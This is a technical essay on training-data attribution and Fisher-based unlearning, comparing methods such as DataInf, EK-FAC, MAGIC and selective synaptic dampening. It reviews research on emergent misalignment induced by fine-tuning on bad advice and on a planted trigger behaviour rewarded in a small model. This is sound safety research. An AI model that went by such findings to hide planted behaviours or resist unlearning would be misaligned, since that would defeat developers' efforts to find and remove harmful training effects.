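Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed DataInf to estimate influence scores for models fine-tuned with LoRA. They start from the identity that equates the average squared gradient with the average Hessian, and correctly state that the average is over labels drawn from the model. They then average over the training labels instead, which gives the empirical Fisher, without explaining why the two averages should agree. They check DataInf against "exact" influence scores, but those scores use the same empirical Fisher, so the check can't reveal an error caused by using the training labels.

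*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) describes LoGra, which compresses gradients as the model computes them. On an 8-billion-parameter model, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC. The paper's sample code collects K-FAC statistics from the ordinary training loss, which uses labels from the data. The paper's theory also assumes that the mean squared gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian roughly equals the eigenvalue, which is true only if the second moment of the gradients matches the Hessian.

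TrackStar can search an entire pretraining corpus. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used it on 160 billion tokens in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They call its matrix a Gauss-Newton approximation, but they build it from loss gradients on the training text, and Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) call it an empirical Fisher in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library. TrackStar then mixes in a second matrix, built from gradients on the evaluation questions, with a weight of 90% or 99%. The mixture no longer approximates the curvature of the training loss, but without it the top results tended to be texts that resembled the question's template.

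TRAK is a less clear case. Its matrix can be described as an empirical Fisher in the versions that use gradients of the loss, but Chang and colleagues note that the original version uses the gradient of a margin instead. The margin is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label, and its gradient is the log-likelihood gradient divided by 1 − p. Dividing by 1 − p removes the residual, as Wu and colleagues' correction to the empirical Fisher does, and leaves only the squared input in the two-class example.

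| Method | What it inverts | Labels | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence functions (2023) | Damped GGN, which equals the true Fisher | Sampled from the model | Explains why the labels must be sampled |
| DataInf | Empirical Fisher for each layer | Given | An identity that holds for sampled labels |
| LoGra | Projected Hessian, with K-FAC statistics in the sample code | Given | Assumes that squared gradients match the Hessian |
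| TRAK, original version | Second moment of projected margin gradients | Given, with the residual divided out | Presented as a Gauss-Newton approximation |
| TrackStar | Projected empirical Fisher, mixed with evaluation gradients | Given | Presented as a Gauss-Newton approximation; mixing suppresses template matches |
| Gradient product or cosine | Nothing | – | Less computation |
| Similarity of internal activations | Nothing | – | Less computation |

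DataInf also makes a second approximation, which can matter more than the labels. It swaps the order of averaging and inverting:

( (1/N) Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ + λI )⁻¹ ≈ (1/N) Σₙ ( gₙgₙᵀ + λI )⁻¹

Each inverse on the right suppresses only the direction of one gradient, so the average of many inverses suppresses very little. Suppose a LoRA matrix has 16,384 weights and the data set has 250 examples, with gradients of equal length. Suppose also that half of each gradient's squared length lies along a direction shared by all the examples, perhaps because the answers have the same format, and half along a direction unique to that example. With damping at a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, the exact inverse gives the shared direction about 1/250 of the weight it gives a unique one, while DataInf gives it half. In this example, DataInf is much closer to a plain product of gradients than to the formula it approximates.

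### Twenty harmful examples among 250

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested DataInf and two other gradient methods on a problem similar to the safety team's. Two 7-billion-weight chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, were fine-tuned on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. Llama complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone and 90.5% after fine-tuning on the mixture, so the harmful examples, as a group, clearly caused the increase.

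For each harmful answer, they then checked whether a method ranked a harmful training example first. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Llama, 20 of 40 harmful | Llama, 20 of 250 harmful | Mistral, 20 of 40 harmful | Mistral, 20 of 250 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 95.0 | 0.1 | 82.5 | 21.2 |
| LiSSA, an iterative solver | 95.0 | 0.3 | 82.5 | 21.2 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 7.3 | 92.5 | 10.0 |
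| Similarity of internal activations | 97.5 | 97.7 | 100 | 96.0 |

With 250 examples, a random guess would be right 8% of the time. The gradient product scored only 0.1% on Llama, so something systematic was ranking harmless examples at the top. One possible cause is gradient size, because a product of gradients gives higher scores to examples with large gradients, whatever their content. Chang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with TRAK. Its mean reciprocal rank for finding sentences that state a given fact was 0.401 with 300 distractors per query, but 0.001 in a search of 19.6 million sentences. They attribute this largely to the margin gradients and to not scaling all gradients to equal length.

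Comparing activations worked far better, but for Mistral, the method's top 20 included only 16% of the harmful examples.

Li, Zhao and colleagues partly blame errors in the inverse curvature. They argue that when the Hessian H has low rank, adding damping λ makes its inverse nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, so the correction has almost no effect. But their proof expands the inverse in powers of H/λ, which requires every eigenvalue of H to be smaller than λ, and low rank doesn't guarantee that. In the 250-example case above, even the eigenvalues of the unique directions are more than 300 times λ.

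Their approximations are a likelier cause. DataInf suppresses too little, as shown above. They also ran LiSSA for only 10 steps, although *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* warns that LiSSA often needs thousands. Stopping so early acts like heavy damping, which would explain why LiSSA's accuracy was within one point of the plain gradient product's in 16 of their 18 comparisons. The study is good evidence against these fast methods, but it reveals little about how an accurate inverse would perform.

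They also argue that influence functions are flawed by definition, because changes in the weights don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply. This comparison ignores the direction of the change. An influence score multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the query, so two changes of equal length can have opposite effects.

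*IF-Guide* (2025), a method for making language models less toxic, also found standard influence functions ineffective at locating toxic training data. It adapted the scores to work on individual tokens.

### Does curvature matter little, or were the estimates too poor?

An influence function query is ordinarily a particular answer, so the top results can be texts that merely share its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait, such as "evil", and estimates how each training example affects activity along that direction.

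They then simplify the formula by replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix and dropping the Jacobians, which describe how the activations respond to the weights. This gives Projection Difference, which compares the trait's activity on a training answer with its activity on the model's own answer to the same prompt. Vector Filter uses only the training answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter. The speed-up of more than 20 times therefore applies only to Vector Filter, and the 1,161 seconds exclude the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian.

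To test the rankings, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets, each half benign and half misaligned, then removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained. Removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence changed the "evil" score most. The simplified methods often matched or beat ordinary influence functions when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They did worse when the data and questions differed, and Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely on a set of flawed mathematics solutions.

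Vector Filter did best on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning on all of it raised the "evil" score, where lower is better, from about 0.5 to 2.3 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of curvature, so they can't show how much it matters. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions use the same kind of EK-FAC matrix, so the advantage of Concept Influence comes from the query. Vector Filter drops both the curvature and the gradients. Running Concept Influence with the identity matrix in place of EK-FAC would isolate the effect, but the experiments didn't include that test. They also fixed the damping at 0.001, which would erase most of the curvature correction if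 most of the eigenvalues were smaller than that.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. For the same misaligned behaviour, it ranks the training data with EK-FAC and with the cosine between gradients, which uses no curvature. Across three data sets, filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate only slightly more than filtering by the cosine. This suggests that curvature, as currently estimated, adds little when filtering fine-tuning data, although the test doesn't isolate curvature because the cosine also removes the effect of gradient size.

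Predicting the results of retraining is a harder test, and the approximations lose a lot of accuracy on it. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared each method's predictions with 400 retrained models. The scores are linear datamodelling scores (LDS), averaged over 50 queries.

| Method | How it treats training | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every training step | 0.983 |
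| SOURCE | Approximates the training run in a few segments | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Inverts the curvature at the final weights | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Inverts a compressed, mixed empirical Fisher at the final weights | 0.184 |

MAGIC works backwards through the recorded training run to calculate how the query's loss would respond to each example's weight, without inverting a curvature matrix. Although this is still a first-order estimate, it predicted the retrained models almost perfectly. This is evidence that, at least for fine-tuning, the other methods' errors come mostly from how they approximate training, rather than from influence being the wrong thing to measure.

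Curvature may not account for all of that error. EK-FAC also ignores the order of the training data and everything that happened in training before the final weights. TrackStar compresses its gradients, so we can't attribute its lower score to the labels. But ASTRA's gains over EK-FAC on smaller problems came largely from solving for the inverse more accurately, so handling curvature more accurately can help.

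A score that takes little compute may be enough for filtering a fine-tuning set, but for predicting what retraining would do, the estimates have been too poor to show that curvature is unimportant. None of these comparisons changes only the source of the labels, so they can't show how much of the error comes from the empirical Fisher. The GPT-2 test could show this by comparing two EK-FAC matrices, one computed with sampled labels and one with the given labels, with damping tuned separately for each. The same 400 retrained models would serve for both.

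### What does it take to confirm a cause?

Paulo and colleagues show that a ranking of training examples can be useful without fully explaining a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC scored highest lowered this to 40%. Removing a random 20% barely changed it, and removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%.

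So the ranking contains information about causes, but the top fifth of the data was not the only cause of the behaviour. Every example was bad advice, so the remaining four fifths were enough to teach it. Even a model trained on only a low-scoring 5% of the data gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

They trained 12 models for each filter, with different starting weights and data orders. A smaller experiment could easily have missed the effect. Each model gave 440 answers. If the answers were independent, the difference between one model at 45% and another at 40% would have a standard error of 3.3 points, so a 5-point drop could be due to chance. With 12 models on each side, the standard error falls to about 1 point, not counting any real variation between training runs.

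They also compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, on a mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. A method's accuracy at finding harmful-looking examples, which is what Li, Zhao and colleagues mainly measured, is therefore an imperfect measure of how well it finds the examples that affect misalignment.

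Influence also depends on the model. In the career and education data, the rank correlation between two models' scores was sometimes negative, while different training seeds of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A team that can't compute gradients for its own model should be wary of using another model's scores.

Similarity between a document's content and a harmful behaviour can be even weaker evidence that the document caused it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) identified internal features that make models misaligned when amplified, then searched a million web documents for text that activates them. The matching documents featured villains, domination and manipulation. But fine-tuning on these documents, lightly reformatted as answers, made at most 4.6% of responses misaligned, and 32% of the responses in that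 case were incoherent. Question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same documents raised misalignment to as much as 10.8%. In the largest model tested, such pairs raised it to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents with the same settings.

The content clearly contributes, but so does its form. The experiment does not rule out that such documents shaped the features during pretraining, which is very different from fine-tuning on 1,000 texts. Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational for this reason.

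A planted behaviour gives a cleaner test because the experimenter knows its cause. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used reinforcement learning to reward a small language model for answering one nonsense word with another. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded attempts made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, while removing the same number of other attempts changed nothing.

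The attribution methods had a precision of about 0.4 in finding the training steps that caused the behaviour, where chance would give 0.09. But ranking the steps by gradient size, without any reference to the behaviour, scored 0.39 to 0.42 and beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. The attribution methods had therefore mostly found the steps in which the model learned anything at all. When Nautiyal ranked individual attempts, the results changed between training runs, and even between two sets of answers sampled from the same model. A safety team that relies on a ranking should also report how well gradient size alone does.

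Retraining can also confirm that certain data contributed to a behaviour without showing that removing the data is enough to eliminate it. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text related to biosecurity and used MAGIC to score every token. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The top tokens evidently taught the model something relevant, but such a small rise doesn't show that the model lost the hazardous knowledge.

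A counterfactual claim about training data needs a test that compares several models retrained without the suspect examples with several retrained without a random set of the same size. Teams can often run this test for fine-tuning data, but rarely for pretraining data. Chang and colleagues instead train the finished model for one more step on a retrieved text and measure how much the target answer's probability rises. Texts retrieved by TrackStar raised it more than those from a keyword search, although the keyword search was better at finding texts that state the fact.

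Because this test measures how adding a text changes a finished model, it can't show what the model would have learned without that text. Explanations of pretrained behaviour, such as the claim that role-play comes from imitation, therefore remain hypotheses, even when the top-ranked documents look plausible.

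## Does the empirical Fisher find the right weights to change in unlearning?

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces what it learned from certain data. Developers want to remove private details, such as phone numbers, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model without the data is the most reliable approach, but it takes too much compute for a large model and requires knowing which documents the model learned the unwanted knowledge from.

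Some unlearning methods edit the trained weights, which takes less compute than retraining the model. Editing all the weights tends to damage other abilities, so some methods change only those that matter much more for the data to be forgotten (the forget set) than for the rest (the retained set). To find them, these methods usually score the weights with the empirical Fisher, whose entries are smallest where the model fits its labels best. Weights can therefore get very low scores on data the model has memorised, which is often the data a developer wants to remove.

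### How selective synaptic dampening works

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, start from a crude rule: set every weight to zero if it has any importance for the forget set. This would ruin the model, because nearly every weight has some importance for nearly everything. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) refines the rule in four steps:

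1. Compute each weight's importance on the full training set, I_D, and store it. The developer can then discard the training data.
2. Compute each weight's importance on the forget set, I_F.
3. Select the weights for which I_F > α I_D.
4. Multiply each selected weight by β = min(λ I_D / I_F, 1).

The threshold α sets how specialised a weight must be before SSD changes it, and λ sets how strongly SSD shrinks it. SSD multiplies each selected weight by β, which is always below λ/α. Most of the image tests use α = 10 and λ = 1, so every selected weight shrinks to less than a tenth of its value, which is close to deletion.

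Ideally, the comparison would use the retained set, but that would require recomputing its scores for every request. Foster and colleagues use the full training set instead, because the two sets are nearly the same when the forget set is small. Since the full set includes the forget set, I_D is at least s times I_F, where s is the forget set's share of the data, so the ratio I_F/I_D cannot exceed 1/s. With α = 10, SSD could not select any weights when forgetting one of ten equally common classes.

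To justify the scores, Foster and colleagues write that the diagonal of the Fisher "is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss". This holds on average when the labels are drawn from the model. A follow-up paper, *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024), says that in practice the score is the squared gradient of the loss and that computing it requires the correct label. This makes the score the empirical Fisher, which is not guaranteed to equal the second derivative.

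### When only one side of the ratio is wrong

An error that affects both of SSD's scores equally cancels in the ratio, but memorisation can distort one side and leave the other intact. Suppose a weight has a squared input of 100 on the forget examples, which the model has memorised and answers correctly with a probability of 0.99. On the retained examples its squared input is 1, and the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. The two-class formulas from earlier give these scores:

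| | Squared input | p | Labels that agree | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget examples | 100 | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Retained examples | 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Ratio, forget to retained | | | | 11 | 0.11 |

Under the true Fisher, the weight is 11 times as important for the forget set as for the retained set, so SSD selects it at α = 10 and shrinks it to an eleventh of its value. Under the empirical Fisher, the same weight seems nine times more important for the retained set, so SSD leaves it unchanged.

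Rescaling all the scores together can't fix this. A developer could correct the forget scores alone by dividing both α and λ by 99, and SSD would then treat this weight correctly, but it could wrongly shrink others. For example, another weight might have a squared input of 1 on both sets and act on forget examples that the model predicts at 0.9 and gets right 90% of the time. Its ratio is 1 under either matrix, so SSD should leave it alone. With the new settings, SSD would select it and shrink it to about a hundredth of its value, although it is just as important for the retained data as for the forget data.

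Dividing α and λ by a single number works only if the empirical Fisher distorts every weight's ratio by the same factor. This is unlikely for a private document in a language model's training data, because the model may have memorised the digits of a phone number but still predict the ordinary words around it with less confidence.

The error can also make SSD select a weight that it should leave alone. Suppose a weight has a squared input of 1 on both sets, and the model confidently contradicts the labels in the forget set, giving them a probability of 0.01. The true ratio is then 0.11, but the empirical ratio is 10.9. This could happen when a developer tries to remove mislabelled examples that the model never learned.

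Su, He and colleagues (2026) apply Fisher-based unlearning to small quantum classifiers in *From membership privacy leakage to Quantum Machine Unlearning*. They take a weight's high Fisher score on particular samples as a sign that the weight has memorised them. But they compute the empirical Fisher, and its scores on those samples fall as the model memorises them.

The true Fisher also has a drawback, because it doesn't depend on the labels in the data. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget its harmful replies to a set of prompts but keep its refusals of the same prompts. If the label is the whole reply, the two sets have identical inputs, so the true Fisher gives every weight a ratio of exactly 1 and SSD can't select any. The empirical Fisher uses the labels, so it can differ between the two sets. The true Fisher suits SSD only when the inputs identify what the model should forget,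 such as when they are questions about a particular person.

### SSD's results, with and without the Fisher

SSD's main predecessor, Fisher forgetting, adds random noise to the weights. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto proposed it in 2020. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) gives the rule as

θ_new = θ + (a/F)^(1/4) × noise

where a sets the strength and F is the Fisher on the remaining data. Weights that the remaining data need get the least noise. The noise is there to hide any difference between the edited model and one retrained without the forget set, and the method assumes that these two are already close. The fourth root makes the rule tolerant of errors: a score that is 99 times too small makes the noise only about three times too large. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021) uses the same rule but defines its "Fisher matrix" as the Hessian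 of the loss, which avoids the empirical Fisher's error.

Foster and colleagues compared the two methods on image classifiers. In one test, they tried to make a ResNet-18 trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 forget the rocket class. The table also includes the result for SSD's label-free variant from the later paper. The attack column shows how often an attacker, looking only at the model's outputs, judged that the rocket images had been in the training data. All figures are percentages.

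| Model | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on rockets | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.27 | 80.90 | 93.40 |
| Retrained without rockets | 72.83 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Fisher forgetting | 1.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SSD | 74.54 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| Label-free SSD | 75.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Fisher forgetting reduced the classifier to guessing and took 28,744 seconds, compared with 1,805 for retraining. SSD took 120 seconds, changed only 1.7% of the weights, and came close to the retrained model.

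SSD also matched retraining when the task was to forget 100 random images from CIFAR-10, but so did the original model, before any unlearning. The attack succeeded on 74.2% of the images with the retrained model, 72.7% with SSD and 75.8% with the original model, so we can learn little about SSD from this test.

The label-free variant takes its score from Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), which measures a weight's effect on the length of the network's output vector. Foster and colleagues introduced this variant for cases where the correct labels are unavailable. They could also have used the true Fisher, which samples labels from the model and so needs only the inputs.

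On CIFAR-100, both versions used α = 10 and λ = 1, so only the score differed. Across five classes and two architectures, both reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero in nine of ten cases. In the tenth, which removed the lamp class from a vision transformer, the label-free version reduced accuracy to zero, while SSD left it at 36.89%. When SSD removed the baby class from ResNet-18, accuracy on the other classes fell to 44.05%, compared with 73.10% after retraining.

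These results show that SSD can forget a whole class without a Fisher matrix. They are weaker evidence that the choice of score never matters, because some weights in a classifier may affect almost only one class. If a weight affects only the forget class, any score that averages over examples gives it the maximum ratio of 1/s, which is 100 for one class of CIFAR-100. SSD would therefore select that weight using the true Fisher, the empirical Fisher or the MAS score.

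The label-free version's response to α fits this explanation. Any value from 5 to 25 removed rockets completely and kept accuracy on the other classes between 74.7% and 76.1%. At α = 1 that accuracy fell to 16.9%, and at α = 50 the model still recognised 71.9% of rockets. Some of a class's weights seem to stand out so clearly that a fivefold error in the ratio is harmless. The error in the worked example is much larger, at 99-fold, and it affects a weight that both sets use.

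The problem may also be harder to see in image classifiers because they usually fit all their training classes about equally well. The empirical Fisher then shrinks the ratio's numerator and denominator by similar factors, so the ratio changes little.

### A correction that made forgetting less reliable

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, found that the original code for SSD averages the gradients in each mini-batch before squaring them. It therefore computes the batched empirical Fisher, and its scores depend on how it shuffles the data. They corrected the code to square each example's gradient separately.

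They then trained 75 ResNet-18 models from different random seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every model. The table shows how much accuracy varied between the trained models, as a standard deviation in percentage points (the square root of the average variance).

| | Whole class: forgotten | Whole class: retained | Subclass: forgotten | Subclass: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 0.3 | 11.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
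| SSD, corrected code | 21.3 | 9.6 | 17.2 | 0.8 |

Lanyon and colleagues write that the correction made SSD more stable across training seeds and brought it closer to retraining. Accuracy on the retained data did become more stable, especially for subclasses. But accuracy on the forgotten data became far less stable, so the corrected SSD probably failed to forget in some models.

The batch formula suggests why. Images in a forget set come from one class, so their gradients tend to point the same way and don't cancel when averaged, whereas gradients from the many classes in the full training set mostly do. If a weight's squared mean gradient on the forget set is a fraction c of its mean squared gradient, averaging over batches of b images multiplies the ratio I_F/I_D by about 1 + (b − 1)c, which is 13.6 when b = 64 and c = 0.2. The original code would therefore select many more weights at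 α = 10, making forgetting more reliable but causing more damage elsewhere. The batching error may also have offset part of the error from using given labels, since memorisation lowers the ratio.

Lanyon and colleagues did not retune α for the corrected code, though they say someone should. Without retuning, we can't tell from the comparison which scores rank the weights better. Both versions also use the given labels, so the comparison doesn't test the true Fisher.

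The seed study weakens the evidence for SSD more generally. SSD's inventors ran it once on each trained model because it was supposed to be deterministic, and reported no variation. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that estimating the corrected method's average accuracy on a forgotten class to within one percentage point would require about 1,750 trained models on average. Bad Teacher, an unlearning method that trains the model to imitate an incompetent one on the forget set, would require 12.

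### Fisher scores in language models

Methods for language models have mostly inherited the empirical Fisher, but they use it in several ways.

Some methods compare importance on two data sets, as SSD does. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) observes that unlearning with LoRA takes many steps, so it initializes the LoRA matrices with the parts of each weight matrix that have a higher empirical Fisher on the forget set than on the retained set. An error in this comparison would give the training a worse starting point. Later training steps could correct the error, but SSD has no such steps.

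*SUV* (2025), a method for removing copyrighted text, correctly equates the true Fisher with the expected Hessian. It then switches to the empirical Fisher because the full matrix would take too much memory. But the memory saving comes from keeping only the diagonal, which a developer can also compute for the true Fisher by sampling labels from the model. The choice of labels matters for copyrighted text because the passages to remove are the ones that the model can reproduce almost word for word.

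Other methods use the difference between two sets of weights. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. This can remove too much, so *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) scales the change for each weight separately, using either absolute gradients or the diagonal Fisher. *FIRM* (2026) merges updates from several organisations that can't share their data, some of which want knowledge removed and others want it preserved. Each organisation estimates its own diagonal empirical Fisher at the same pretrained weights. The Fisher is used only to estimate how sensitive the model is to each weight, and the direction of the edit comes from the fine-tuned changes.

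The rest use the Fisher to protect the retained data. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) builds an inverse empirical Fisher from batches of retained data and multiplies the unlearning step by it. Because this inverse is approximate, the paper also offers a version of Fisher forgetting that adds noise.

*AIM* (2026) removes knowledge about particular people from models that process images and text. It divides its updates by a diagonal Fisher for the retained data. It sets the damping to the mean of the diagonal and adjusts the step size in proportion to the Fisher, so an error that scaled every entry equally would cancel. The damping also limits other errors, because a weight with zero importance gets at most twice the step of a weight with average importance. Underestimating a weight's importance therefore does little harm if it is already below average, but could still make the update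 much larger if the weight is very important.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, avoid selecting weights altogether. Their method, K-FADE, looks for the change d that raises the loss on the forget set most for a given KL divergence on the retained inputs. The divergence is about ½dᵀGd, where G is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which here equals the true Fisher. The best direction is then

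d ∝ (G + δI)⁻¹ ∇L_F

where L_F is the loss on the forget set and δ is the damping. K-FADE approximates G with K-FAC.

This formula uses the given labels and the true Fisher for different purposes. The forget set's labels enter through the gradient, which identifies the answers to suppress. The true Fisher measures only how far the predictions on retained inputs would move, so it needs no labels. K-FADE can therefore suppress a harmful reply while preserving other behaviour on the same prompts, which SSD with the true Fisher could not do.

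McKinney and colleagues tested K-FADE on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and ToFU, which tests whether a model can forget invented authors. They report that it suppressed the unwanted answers while changing other outputs less than previous methods did. On ToFU, a single step improved forgetting and general performance over earlier results. Fine-tuning afterwards still weakened the unlearning, but applying the same saved update again often restored it. These gains could come from the true Fisher, from K-FAC's accounting for interactions between weights, or from other parts of the method.

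### Labels, the diagonal or separable weights?

*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that the labels can't explain. The experiment tested whether methods can delete any single training example on request. A small network learned a probability for every combination of a colour and a shape. The training data contained each pair exactly once, so the correct probabilities were all equal.

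They then used each method to delete one pair at a time and sampled from the edited model. A pair counted as covered if a detector flagged it in at least 90% of trials when it was the target for deletion, and in at most 5% of trials when any other pair was. The last column shows how much of the target's original probability remained with 256 pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Covered, 16 pairs | Covered, 64 pairs | Covered, 256 pairs | Probability left |
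|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning on the other pairs, 80 updates | 52.1 | 0 | 0 | 58.1 |
| SSD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.02 |
| Diagonal empirical Fisher update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93.1 |

Most approximate methods did badly at 256 pairs, where the best in the main comparison covered 16.5%. Some needed only more training. Fine-tuning for 800 updates left 0.05% of the target's probability and covered every pair in a supplementary test. SSD, run with α = 10 and λ = 1, had almost no effect at any size, though a lower threshold might have increased its effect.

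The true Fisher could not have helped SSD here. The network predicts pairs without any input, so its true Fisher is the same for the forget set as for the full data, and the ratio between the two is 1 for every weight. The network also receives colour and shape separately, so each weight in its first layer is used for a whole colour or a whole shape. A method that shrinks individual weights may therefore find none that is used for only one pair.

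The diagonal empirical Fisher update is a single influence-function step that divides the target's gradient by the damped Fisher diagonal of the full data. The original network matched the equal probabilities almost exactly, so labels sampled from the model would have had nearly the same distribution as labels from the data. The empirical and true Fisher should therefore be nearly equal, and the failure must have another cause.

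The target keeps much of its probability partly because the update takes only one step. Suppose a model had a separate raw score for each of the 256 pairs. An influence step with the exact, full Fisher and no damping would lower the target's score by 256/255, leaving about 37% of its probability. The diagonal update left 93%, and much of that difference probably comes from ignoring interactions between weights or from the damping of 0.01.

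The diagonal form can fail even when every entry is exact. Suppose a model has two weights, and the answer to be forgotten depends on w₁ − w₂ while the answer to be retained depends on w₁ + w₂, with equal confidence in both. Each weight matters equally to both answers, so SSD selects neither. Yet raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes only the answer to be forgotten. The full Fisher for the retained data has zero curvature in that direction, so a method like K-FADE could find the direction if its approximation preserved the interaction between the weights. McKinney and colleagues reject diagonal approximations for this reason.

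If both answers depended on w₁ + w₂, no matrix could separate them. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested how much this kind of overlap matters by applying the same three unlearning algorithms to different models, using the same data. With all three, models whose internal representations overlapped less forgot more of the targeted knowledge for the same loss of other knowledge.

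In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 1 and 7 billion weights on the details of groups of invented people. They made the knowledge separable by confining each group's updates to its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Leading unlearning methods suppressed the details in the model's answers but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover them. A simple gradient method erased the details much more thoroughly when it was given the correct locations. Finding the right weights therefore matters when knowledge has a definite location, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training stores knowledge this way.

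Even an exact true Fisher might do badly on their test, because it measures how sensitive the output is to each weight, and the goal of the test is to find the weights that training changed. A weight's gradient depends on its input and on the signal flowing back to its output, and neither depends directly on whether the weight was free to change during training. Since the locations are random within each layer, weights inside and outside them could easily have similar Fisher scores.

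None of these experiments changes only the source of the labels. Lanyon and colleagues changed how the code handles batches, and the label-free version of SSD replaced the whole score. A direct test would run SSD with per-example gradients, once with given labels and once with sampled ones, and tune α and λ separately for each. It would need many trained models. It would also need a forget set that the models have memorised much more closely than the retained data, because the two ratios should differ most in that case. Comparing both versions with models retrained without the forget set would show which comes closer to real forgetting.

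## How can an importance score be checked before a safety argument relies on it?

A developer who wants to release a model, or continue training it, may have to explain in writing why that is safe. The explanation can be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats them as an aspiration, because new capabilities make models too complex to assess as rigorously as aircraft or reactors.

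*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common layout for safety cases, made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Developers can easily leave out the arguments. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for supporting the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks with evidence alone. A table of Fisher scores offered as proof that certain weights produce a model's refusals would also lack an argument. That argument would have to show that the code computed the intended matrix, that the matrix predicts changes in the output, and that those changes affect refusals. The checks that can support it range from reading a few lines of code to retraining the model.

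### Read the code

The first step is to find out where the labels come from. curvlinops' *Linear operators*, the manual for a Python library that computes curvature matrices, lists four settings for K-FAC and EK-FAC. The default draws one label per input from the model. The other three use the exact second derivatives of the loss, use the labels in the data (the empirical Fisher), or replace the gradient part of the matrix with the identity. A paper that reports only "K-FAC, computed with curvlinops" could have used any of the four.

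The loss used to compute the score also needs checking. Bergson, the attribution library that Quirke and colleagues built, has an option called label smoothing, off by default, which moves some of the target probability from the correct label to the others. It prevents near-zero gradients on confident predictions, which can cause numerical problems, but it also changes the score. In the two-class model, smoothing of 0.1 lowers the correct label's target from 1 to 0.95. The squared residual then rises from 0.0001 to 0.0016 at p = 0.99 and falls to zero at p = 0.95.

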